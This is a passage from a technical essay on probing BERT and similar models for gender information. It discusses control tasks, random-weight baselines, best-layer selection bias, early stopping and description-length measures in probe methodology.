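The researcher should average over many random labellings, because any one of them may resemble the real labels by chance. If half of the 60 occupations are "male", a random labelling with the same proportions will usually agree with the real labels for between 22 and 38 of them. Even the averaged result may be inconclusive. If a probe scores 98% on the real labels and 97% on random ones, its selectivity is one point, but BERT might still have a strong gender association, because a probe that can score 97% by memorising leaves little room for the association to raise the score.

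An occupation-held-out split avoids this problem and makes the control task almost redundant. A random label for "carpenter" does not help predict the random label for "plumber", so control accuracy should be about 50%. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports this effect for tasks about short word sequences, where no sequence occurred in both the training and the test data. The control probes did worse than a constant guess on the unseen sequences, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

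Researchers also disagree about what control accuracy measures. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, even though the paper's other experiments suggested it was the least able to learn a task by itself. The paper concludes that hidden states can contribute to success on a control task. This seems right, because a probe can recall a word's random label only if the hidden state identifies the word. For occupations, control accuracy therefore measures how well the probe and hidden states together allow memorisation, which is still the right quantity to subtract.

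### Models that have never read a text

Another baseline is a network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained multilayer probes on hidden states from trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. The probes predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer categories that describe a word's role in its sentence. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the better of two layers, along with the accuracy of a rule that gives each word its most common tag.

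| | Part of speech, all probe data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Most common tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only about three points behind on part of speech and eight on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights mix the words of a sentence without erasing them, which lets a probe memorise combinations of words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to identify neighbouring words from a hidden state, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. With 1% of the data, the probe had far fewer examples to memorise, and the untrained network fell below the simple rule.

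The same test would be easy to run on Winogender. BERT with random weights has no gender associations, so if a probe on its hidden states predicts occupation labels well, it must be memorising occupations or relying on a flaw in the data. A low score would be harder to interpret, because a random network lacks BERT's attention head for linking pronouns to earlier mentions. The occupation could therefore be harder to decode from the pronoun's hidden state than in trained BERT, even if neither model contained a stereotype.

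Hewitt and Liang's results also show why a random network can't replace a control task. Linear probes for part of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone, training appears to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained version and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied much less on word identity.

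### Is memorising legitimate?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Researchers cannot calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy, a measure of the error in its predicted probabilities, gives an upper bound. If "male" and "female" are equally common, H(T) is one bit, so a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits means the hidden state carries at least 0.6 bits about the label. A better probe brings this estimate closer to the true value, so on this view finding information is the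 same as learning the task.

As Alain and Bengio pointed out, information cannot increase from one layer to the next. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, no layer as a whole loses any either. A Winogender sentence names the occupation, and the occupation determines the label, so the full bit of information about the label is present in the initial vectors and in all 12 layers. Measuring the amount of information therefore cannot identify a layer where the label first appears.

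Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with a default answer for unknown words, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They point out that people memorise too when they learn words, and ask "why should we punish memorization?" They also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which a multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s" for plurals. Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that less selective probes may be less faithful to the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall and are therefore less likely to mislead.

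They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about part of speech in only five of them. It provided more about grammatical dependencies in all 11, but at most 12% more. They conclude that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself. An occupation label depends entirely on the occupation, so the rest of the sentence can add nothing, and by their measure BERT's hidden states have no advantage over the list of 60 occupations.

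Their argument is convincing if the question is whether someone could recover the label from a hidden state. Yarrabelly and colleagues, however, wanted to find out whether BERT associates occupations with a gender, and a probe's memorising labels that the researchers supplied is no evidence of that. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes can show how easily other parts of a system could use the information, but they call for a rigorous definition of that ease. One candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this measure to Hewitt and Liang's tasks.

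### The luck in choosing a best layer

Memorising is not the only way to get a misleading peak. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on all 60 occupations, always keeping the tested occupation out of the training data, and the hidden states contain nothing useful. The true accuracy is then 50%. If the sentences about one occupation count as a single answer, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

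or about 6.5 percentage points. A single layer would usually score between 37% and 63%.

If the researcher reports the best of BERT's 12 layers, the reported score would average about 60% by luck alone, because the highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard errors above the mean. The chance that at least one layer gets 36 or more of the 60 occupations right is roughly 62%.

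Results from real layers are correlated, because each layer adds to the output of the one before and the same occupations are easy or hard in several layers. If every pair of layers has a correlation of ρ, the best layer's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The best layer would average about 57% with a correlation of 0.5 and about 55% with 0.8. Its score also overstates the true accuracy when probes beat chance. If the true accuracy were 70% in every layer, the best one would average almost 80% with independent layers and about 74% with a correlation of 0.8.

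A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on one half of the occupations and measuring its accuracy on the other half, although 30 occupations give an even noisier estimate. To keep all 60 occupations, the researcher can instead shuffle the labels among them, train and test the probes on all 12 layers again, and record the highest accuracy. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the maximum can get by luck, taking into account the correlation between layers. If the real maximum is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

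That would show that at least one layer beats chance, but not that the fifth layer is better than the fourth or sixth. To test the ranking, the researcher can draw 60 occupations at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate each layer's accuracy from the existing predictions. Over many draws, a layer that is clearly the best should come first almost every time. If the fifth layer came first in only 30% of draws, that would not be enough to show it is the best, even though 30% is well above the roughly 8% expected if all 12 layers were equally good.

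## What does early stopping change in a linear probe?

Early stopping changes which boundary the probe learns. If the hidden states have more dimensions than there are training examples, many linear boundaries fit the labels perfectly, but they can classify a new occupation differently. Training gradually moves the boundary, so the stopping point determines which one the researcher tests. It can also determine which layer appears to contain the most gender information.

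### From the first step to the last

A linear probe usually starts with all its weights at zero, and gradient descent then adjusts them in small steps. The error it tries to reduce is the logistic loss, which is −log p for an example labelled "female" and −log(1 − p) for one labelled "male", where p is the probability the probe gives to "female". With n training examples, each step changes the weights by

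w ← w + (η/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) h_i

where y_i is 1 for "female" and 0 for "male", and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An example counts in proportion to the probe's error on it, y_i − p_i.

When all weights are zero, p is 0.5 for every example, so every error is either 0.5 or −0.5. If the two labels are equally common, the first step gives

w = (η/4)(m_F − m_M)

where m_F and m_M are the average hidden states of the "female" and "male" examples. The probe therefore starts out along the mean-difference direction, and every example has the same influence on it.

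If the labels are unbalanced, the first step also contains part of the average of all hidden states, which is unrelated to gender. Even with balanced labels, the probe can find a good direction and still have poor accuracy, because b is still zero after one step. Suppose the "female" average is (10.5, 1) and the "male" average is (9.5, −1). The first weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the two averages score 12.5 and 7.5. Both scores are positive, so the probe classifies both as "female". Subtracting the overall average from every hidden state before training solves both problems.

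As training continues, the influence of the examples becomes unequal. A "female" example with p = 0.99 has an error of 0.01, while one with p = 0.6 has an error of 0.4 and counts 40 times as much. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where this leads. If a flat boundary can separate the two labels, the weights after t steps are

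w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the weight vector of the maximum-margin classifier, the separating plane that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so the weights keep growing while their direction tends to that of ŵ. Only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine ŵ.

The probe approaches its final direction extremely slowly. The training loss after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. In practice, almost every probe that researchers train this way without a weight penalty stops before it reaches the final direction, whether or not they call it early stopping.

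If a probe is stopped early, carpenters and secretaries influence its boundary as much as salespeople and editors do. After long training, the boundary may depend mainly on the occupations that are hardest to tell apart. This difference can be smaller with very few examples. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that it is common for every training example to be a support vector in high-dimensional data. This could easily happen to a probe on BERT with 60 occupations and 768 dimensions.

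The effect of early stopping also depends on the optimiser. Many researchers train probes with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each weight. Adam's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, and the mean difference determines only the sign of each change. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through the data. Results about plain gradient descent therefore apply only roughly to probes trained with Adam.

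### What the probe learns first

The logistic loss has no simple formula for the steps in between, but a closely related method does. Least squares codes the labels as 1 and −1 and minimises the squared difference between label and score. To follow its training, one can describe the hidden states by uncorrelated components, ordered by how much the examples vary along each of them. If λ_i is the variance along component i, each step of gradient descent multiplies the part that remains to be fitted by 1 − ηλ_i. After t steps, the share of the component that the probe has fitted is

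1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t

The table shows this share in per cent for a learning rate of 0.5.

| Variance of the component | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 40.1 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 39.4 | 99.3 |

A probe that stops after ten steps has learned almost everything it can from the component with a variance of 1 and very little of what it can from the one with a variance of 0.01, regardless of how useful each component is for predicting the label.

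The sum of the shares roughly measures the probe's effective number of weights, known as its effective degrees of freedom. With 60 occupations and one hidden state for each, the hidden states vary along at most 59 components once the average is subtracted. If the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a pattern that Wu and colleagues use in a simulation, a probe with a learning rate of 0.5 has about 3.4 effective weights after ten steps and 31 after a thousand. After complete training it has 59, enough to fit any set of labels for the 60 occupations.

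Early stopping can therefore greatly reduce a probe's capacity. A probe with three or four effective weights cannot memorise 60 arbitrary labels, but it can still use broad differences between occupations, such as between health care and building work, because these probably account for much of the variance.

### Early stopping as a penalty on the weights

Ridge regression limits a probe in a similar way without stopping early. It adds a constant α times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error and finds the exact minimum of the total. The share of component i that it fits is λ_i/(λ_i + α). A small α has little effect on high-variance components but suppresses low-variance ones.

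*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression by setting the ridge penalty α to 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, so more steps mean a weaker penalty. For ten steps with a learning rate of 0.5, α is 0.2. Early stopping then fits 99.9% of a component with a variance of 1, while ridge regression fits 83%. For a component with a variance of 0.01, the figures are 4.9% and 4.8%. No choice of α makes the two methods agree on every component. But for gradient descent with very small steps, the expected squared error of the weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression at the matching α. If both methods use their best settings, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 on average over the possible true weights.

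Ali and colleagues also showed that every step of gradient descent is the exact solution of a problem with a penalty of its own. For component i, the size of that penalty is

λ_i / ((1 − ηλ_i)^(−t) − 1)

Ridge regression uses the same penalty constant for all components. But in the example, stopping after ten steps penalises the component with variance 0.01 about 200 times as heavily as the component with variance 1. A researcher who stops early therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the label depends mainly on the directions in which hidden states vary most.

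Wu and colleagues extended part of this to logistic regression. With α = 1/(ηt) and a small enough learning rate, early stopping and a ridge-type penalty give loosely matching weights throughout training. Their directions differ by at most 45 degrees, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

Their main results support early stopping when the data have more dimensions than examples and the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible probe makes some mistakes. Without early stopping, the weights grow forever and push every predicted probability towards 0 or 1. The loss on new data grows without limit, because the probe gives some wrong labels a probability near 1. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. In some of these problems, early stopping needs a number of examples polynomial in the difficulty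 of the task, whereas any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many.

The theory supports using early stopping to predict the labels of new occupations, but it requires independent examples, and Winogender's four sentences about each occupation are not independent. The best stopping time also depends on the true weights, which the researcher doesn't know. A stopping rule that gives good predictions at every layer does not necessarily make the layers comparable.

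### When gender information is faint

A probe loses accuracy because of chance differences in directions with a larger variance. A small variance alone does not lower accuracy, which depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, one for gender and one for something unrelated. The gender entry is 0.1 for every "female" occupation and −0.1 for every "male" one. It is enough to identify the label perfectly, but its variance is only 0.01, while the unrelated entry has a variance of 1. With 24 training occupations of each kind, the two class averages of the unrelated entry typically differ by about 0.29 by chance, which is more than the difference of 0.2 in the gender entry. A least-squares probe with a learning rate of 0.5 would correctly classify about 53% of new occupations after one step, 64% after ten, and nearly all of them after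 a thousand.

If a later layer made the gender entry ten times as large and changed nothing else, accuracy after ten steps would jump from 64% to almost 100% at that layer, even though the label was already perfectly readable in the layer before. Something like this could happen in BERT when an attention head starts to copy much more of "engineer" into the hidden state for "she".

It is less clear whether gender information in language models is faint in this sense. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, studied 27 concepts, including the contrast between male and female words, in 17 models. They found that these concepts lie disproportionately in low-variance directions of the models' hidden states. This seems to be the situation in which early stopping causes trouble.

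But the paper measures variance in the vectors of the unembedding matrix, which a model uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. The λ_i that govern a probe's training are variances of the hidden states, and a direction can have a small variance in one set of vectors and a large variance in the other. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states might show a different pattern. They also looked mainly at the final layer, did not subtract the average from the unembedding vectors, and tested only models in which a word cannot attend to later words, as it can in BERT. The result is therefore a reason to measure the hidden states' variance along the gender direction in each layer, but not evidence that this variance is small.

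The researchers' own probes give mixed evidence. With a ridge-type penalty, which also works against low-variance directions, probes on a Llama model and a Qwen model averaged more than 99% accuracy. On Gemma-2-9b, accuracy was only 50% for 25 of the 27 concepts. The researchers think the likely cause was the model's internal scaling combined with their decision not to subtract the average hidden state. Another method did find concept directions in Gemma, so the 50% accuracy probably reflects how the probes were trained more than it reflects the model itself.

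### Layers with different scales

Layers can also differ in the overall size of their hidden states. Tripling every entry adds no information, but it makes every λ_i nine times as large. With a learning rate of 0.5, ten steps fit 4.9% of a component with a variance of 0.01 before the tripling and 36.9% of it afterward. For the weights of a logistic probe, tripling the hidden states has exactly the same effect on the scores as multiplying the learning rate by nine. Under Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, tripling them is more like multiplying the learning rate by three.

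Training every probe for the same number of steps therefore compares probes at different stages of training. A single learning rate may not work for all layers either. In least squares, training diverges if ηλ_i is above 2 for any component, so a rate that converges slowly in an early layer can diverge in a late one.

The differences in scale between layers are large in many recent models. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that this total grows multiplicatively if the additions point in roughly the same direction as the total. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the length of the hidden states grows by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. If the variances grow in proportion to the squared length, they increase about 18-fold,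 19-fold and 2-fold respectively.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, showed how such growth can mislead. The study trained probes to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones in the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, then added random noise to the hidden states until accuracy fell below 60%. At one point in the model's training, this took 14.7 times as much noise in late layers as in early ones, which made the late representations look much more robust. But the typical size of a hidden-state entry also grew about eightfold with depth, so the same noise was proportionally much smaller in the late layers. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same typical size and retrained the probes, the ratio stayed close to 2 throughout the model's training. The experiment varied the noise, not the number of probe training steps, but the same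 growth would distort a comparison of early-stopped probes.

BERT is less exposed to this problem because it rescales each hidden state after every addition. This limits the length of the vectors, but not how much they differ between sentences. The initial vectors for "she" are nearly the same in every sentence, and they become more varied as attention adds information from other words. The variance linked to the occupation could therefore change considerably from layer to layer even in BERT. Yarrabelly and colleagues do not mention rescaling the vectors before training their probes.

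The usual remedy is to standardise the hidden states by subtracting the average of each entry in each layer and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this because unequal variances can make comparisons between layers less reliable. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does it for probes with a ridge-type penalty, where an entry with a small variance needs a large weight and so attracts a large penalty. Both papers calculate the averages and standard deviations from the training data alone, which keeps information about the test examples out of the probe.

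Standardising gives each entry the same variance, but directions that combine entries can still differ in variance. If two entries each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, the direction in which they rise together has a variance of 1.98, while the direction in which one rises as the other falls has a variance of 0.02. The probe would still be slow to learn gender information that lies in the second direction.

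A stronger method, called whitening, gives every direction the same variance, but it needs far more data. With 192 training sentences from Winogender, BERT's hidden states would show no variation in at least 577 of the 768 dimensions, so whitening could not rescale them. A researcher could estimate the variances from a large set of other sentences, since this step needs no gender labels. Whitening also amplifies directions that contain only noise, and it would remove the preference for high-variance directions that makes early stopping useful.

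### Choosing when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, trains its probes for 1,000 steps with a version of Adam. Differences in scale between layers would affect a layer-by-layer comparison, but they don't affect these results because the probes use hidden states from a single layer, halfway through the model.

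The number of training steps that works well for one task may be wrong for another. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) trained multilayer probes for parts of speech on a multilingual version of BERT. Stopping before about 24,000 steps, or four passes through the data, could make the probes worse, while training for much longer brought little improvement. Their training sets had at least 177,000 words, so their step count can't be carried over to 240 sentences about occupations.

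The theory that stopping early reduces a probe's capacity seems to conflict with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results, where even limiting training to about 0.6 of a pass through the data hardly changed selectivity. One possible explanation is that they used Adam, which partly evens out how fast a probe learns from high-variance and low-variance entries. Another is that word identity may account for much of the variance in the layer they tested, so even a probe trained for few steps could learn it.

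The main alternative is a patience rule, under which the researcher measures the loss on held-out validation data after every pass and stops training when it has not improved for some time. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) stops training a linear probe once the validation loss has been above its lowest value for more than three passes, or after 50 passes at the latest. Hewitt and Liang also used a patience rule for their default probes, stopping after four passes in a row without a new minimum, in addition to the cap on steps.

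Patience adapts to the scale of each layer, since a probe trains for longer on a layer with small hidden states. But it doesn't limit memorisation if sentences about the same occupations are in both the training and the validation data. Soudry and colleagues proved that the validation loss eventually rises if the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one validation example wrong, because the loss on that example grows with the weights. When a wrong score goes from −2 to −4, the loss on the example rises from 2.13 to 4.02, whereas moving a correct score from 2 to 4 lowers the loss only from 0.13 to 0.02.

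If the probe has memorised that plumbers are "male", it will probably also label the validation sentences about plumbers correctly. Once the probe labels every validation sentence correctly, growing weights only lower the validation loss, so early stopping does not end the training.

Early stopping could also exaggerate differences between layers. In a layer where the occupation is hard to recognise from the pronoun, the probe makes mistakes on the validation set, the loss rises and training ends early. Where the occupation is easier to recognise, training continues until the probe has learned even faint details. A jump in accuracy at the fifth layer could then come partly from longer training.

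Separate validation occupations fix this, but patience on the loss can still stop training while accuracy is improving, because the loss can rise at the same time. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained, the validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend watching the error rate instead. With only a dozen validation occupations, however, the error rate may not change for hundreds of steps. The loss is more sensitive, so neither measure is clearly better for data this small.

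One can also avoid the choice by training to the end with an explicit penalty. The loss then has a single minimum, which does not depend on the learning rate, the starting weights or the number of steps. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a paper on models for brain recordings, rechecked results from early-stopped probes this way, and the findings held up. It tried seven penalty strengths for each probe, chose among them by validation AUC, and counted a fit as complete only if every entry of the gradient was below 0.00001. However, 45 of the 120 chosen fits used the strongest or weakest penalty it tried, so a wider range might have produced better probes.

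The same check would suit the BERT experiment, with the penalty chosen on held-out occupations. Standardising the hidden states would still matter, because tripling them has the same effect as dividing the penalty by nine.

### What an early-stopped score measures

An early-stopped score measures how well a probe can predict the labels from the directions it learns quickly. With plain gradient descent, these are mostly the directions of greatest variance in the hidden states. A high score on held-out occupations is good evidence that information related to the label is present and easy to learn, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is absent, because the information may lie in directions the probe had hardly begun to use.

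Early stopping can reverse which of two layers scores higher. Suppose one layer has a strong signal that is right for 80% of occupations, and another has the faint but perfect signal from the example with two entries. After ten steps, the probes would score about 80% and 64%. After a thousand, they would score about 80% and nearly 100%. A researcher could reasonably use the ten-step scores to find where gender information is most prominent, and the thousand-step scores to find where it is most complete.

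How quickly a new probe learns a label does not measure whether the model uses that information. The model's later layers were trained for a long time and could have learned large weights for a faint direction. The model therefore does not necessarily rely more on prominent signals, and those signals do not necessarily matter more for bias.

The most informative plot for the fifth-layer result would show accuracy on held-out occupations against the number of training steps, with one line per layer and standardised hidden states. It would show whether probes on the earlier layers reach the fifth layer's accuracy when trained for longer, which a single early-stopped score per layer cannot show.

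## Do different classifiers point to the same layers?

Studies variously place gender information in a language model's fifth layer, its last layer, its middle and late layers, or almost all of its layers. Differences in classifiers and scores seem to explain less of this disagreement than the choice of labels and hidden states. In the few cases where researchers scored the same hidden states in more than one way, the scores usually pointed to the same layers.

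### Counting bits instead of correct answers

The best-developed alternative to accuracy is description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, treats probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of p, that label takes −log₂ p bits to send. This is 1 bit for p = 0.5, 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 6.6 bits for p = 0.01.

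But Bob starts without a trained classifier, so in the online code both of them train one as the labels arrive.

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of classifier, its random starting weights and a training procedure, and they divide the examples into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without any predictions, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
3. Both train a classifier on this block. They use the same data and settings, so they end up with the same classifier.
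4. Alice uses its predictions to encode the second block.
5. Both train a new classifier on all the labels sent so far, use it for the next block, and continue until Bob has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1 | their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, and p_i is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. Compression is the number of bits needed to send all n labels without predictions, n log₂ K, divided by L. A value of 1 means that using the hidden states did not reduce the number of bits.

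Suppose a researcher compares two layers using one hidden state for each of 60 occupations, half labelled "male" and half "female". The table shows the probability the classifier gives each correct label and the resulting loss for the block.

| Occupations | Layer A, probability | Layer A, bits | Layer B, probability | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
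| 9 to 16 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 17 to 32 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 9.9 |
| 33 to 60 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 20.5 | | 30.2 |

Both classifiers label the last 28 occupations perfectly, so accuracy on them would show no difference between the layers. But compression is 2.9 for layer A and 2.0 for layer B, because the classifier needs fewer examples to learn the labels from layer A.

Compression can exceed 1 even if the hidden states don't help predict the label. If 70% of the labels are "male", a classifier that has learned only this proportion uses 0.88 bits per label, which gives a compression of about 1.13.

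### One learning curve or another

Description length summarises a learning curve, which plots a classifier's error against the number of examples it has trained on. Each label adds the classifier's loss on it at that stage, so the total is roughly the area under the curve. Early-stopped accuracy is one point on a different curve, which plots accuracy against training steps for a probe that has all its training examples from the start. A layer therefore gets a higher description length if the probe needs many examples to learn from it, and a lower early-stopped accuracy if the probe needs many steps.

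Both scores depend on more than the layer. Suppose a classifier on one layer learns enough from ten examples to reduce the code length from 1 bit per label to 0.5, but never improves further. On another layer, it learns nothing from the first 100 examples and then needs only 0.2 bits per label. The first layer has the shorter total description length until there are 250 labels, after which the second does. Winogender has at most 240 suitable sentences, so in this example a somewhat larger dataset would reverse the ranking.

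The online code also requires a decision about when to stop training, because Alice and Bob train a classifier for every block. After long training on a handful of occupations, a probe predicts probabilities close to 0 or 1. A single confident mistake can then add more than six bits to the description length, so the result for a small dataset may depend heavily on the stopping rule or on a penalty on the weights.

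### Do accuracy and description length agree?

Voita and Titov tested the online code on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks. They applied a probe with two hidden layers to ELMo's initial vectors and two upper layers. The first block contained 0.1% of the words, and the total sent roughly doubled with each further block. The table shows accuracy in per cent and description length in thousands of bits. As before, the control task gives each distinct word a random tag.

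| | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the initial vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones. But the random tags took 75% more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them separately for each word.

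Accuracy barely distinguishes the first layer from the second. The first layer was ahead by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed, and the second was ahead by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Description length clearly separated the two layers for all five seeds, and also in ten versions of the probe with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Across those versions, it ranged from 87,000 to 96,000 bits for the first layer and from 107,000 to 116,000 for the second. Accuracy also favoured the first layer in all ten versions, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the two scores agree there on the better layer, and description length mainly makes the difference easier to see. None of the ten versions used a linear probe or a different stopping rule, so the results don't show that description length is stable under those changes.

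Voita and Titov also scored seven language tasks with a second method, the variational code. Alice sends the classifier's weights explicitly, and their cost counts towards the total:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i)]

In this formula, α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far β has moved from α. Weights that need little precision add little to the KL term, so training removes units the classifier doesn't need. For part of speech on ELMo's first layer, the probe began with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. It kept 55 and 35 of them when trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on random ones.

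The scores for the seven tasks can be compared directly because they all use the same language model and data. Accuracy and the online code were best on the same upper layer of ELMo in all seven tasks. The variational code was best on the other upper layer in two, naming entities and classifying relations. For relations, accuracy was 75.2% on the first layer and 77.0% on the second. The online code was also slightly better on the second layer, at 8,600 bits against 8,800, but the variational code was better on the first, at 8,000 bits against 8,400. Two ways of estimating the same quantity can therefore rank layers with similar scores differently. The agreement on the other tasks is also weaker evidence than it would be with BERT's twelve layers, because ELMo has only two upper layers to choose from.

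Description length needs the same protection as accuracy against a probe that memorises occupations. Suppose Bob could learn an occupation's label from one sentence and then recognise the occupation in later sentences. Alice would need one bit for the first sentence about each of the 60 occupations and almost nothing for the other 180 of the 240 Winogender sentences. Compression would approach 4 even if the labels were random. Putting all four sentences about an occupation in the same block prevents this, because Alice then encodes them before Bob has trained on any of them.

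### Gender in BERT's last layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied the online code to every layer of several models. The main ones were BERT-base (the 12-layer model discussed so far), the larger BERT-large, a BERT variant named RoBERTa-base, and JINA Embeddings, which search systems use to find relevant documents. The texts were 396,347 biographies from *Bias in Bios*, each labeled with the stated gender of the person described.

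They compared each model with a copy that had random weights, and defined a layer as biased if

C_trained − C_random > δ

where C is the compression at that layer and δ is a threshold whose value they leave open. The paper describes compression as the online code's length divided by the cost without predictions. But its values of up to about 24 only make sense the other way round, since a label with two possible values should not cost 24 bits.

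Compression was highest in the last layer of every model. It fell through most of the earlier layers, and near the end it was lower in the trained models than in the untrained ones, so those layers are not biased by the paper's definition. If the biographies contain pronouns, a probe may be able to detect them even in an untrained network. The results for the earliest layers are less clear, because the main analysis reports high compression from the first layer of BERT-large and none in the initial layers of BERT-base, while a later passage says the lower layers of all models contain little compressible gender information.

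Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this as a two-phase process in which the models first encode less gender information, in favour of general linguistic features, and then encode more of it again. The information may instead stay in the network but move between tokens or become harder to learn from a few examples. Measuring compression at each layer cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study also tested whether methods for reducing bias lower compression. Counterfactual data augmentation, which rewrites gendered words in the training text, had the largest effect when the researchers used it from the start of training, lowering compression in BERT-large's last layer from 23.08 to 11.98. When they applied it after the original training, compression fell only to 20.34. Extra dropout after training raised compression in BERT-base from 23.47 to 24.63.

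The underlying change is smaller than it looks from these numbers. For a label with two possible values, a compression of C corresponds to an average probability (geometric mean) of 2^(−1/C) for the correct label. The drop in compression from 23.08 to 11.98 therefore lowers this probability from 97.0% to 94.4%. Gender remained very easy to read from BERT-large even after the most effective treatment. In BERT-base, the probability rose from 97.1% to 97.2%, which could easily be noise.

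The paper concludes that changing a model's outputs and changing its hidden states are separate matters, but its figures support this only weakly. With dropout after training, BERT-base chose the stereotyped sentence in 57.25% of gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs, down from 58.02%, while compression rose. With data augmentation after training, BERT-large's stereotype score rose from 55.34% to 56.87%, while compression fell. The gender part of CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs, so these changes in score amount to only two and four pairs.

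Further training on a task had a much clearer effect. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained three of the models to recognise a person's occupation from a biography, compression of gender fell substantially, most of all in the last layers. It often dropped below that of a random network trained on the same task. They suggest that much of the bias in such systems may come from the classifier added on top. A few passes through a new dataset can remove the peak in the last layer, so the peak is not a fixed property of BERT's architecture.

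### Probes with curved boundaries

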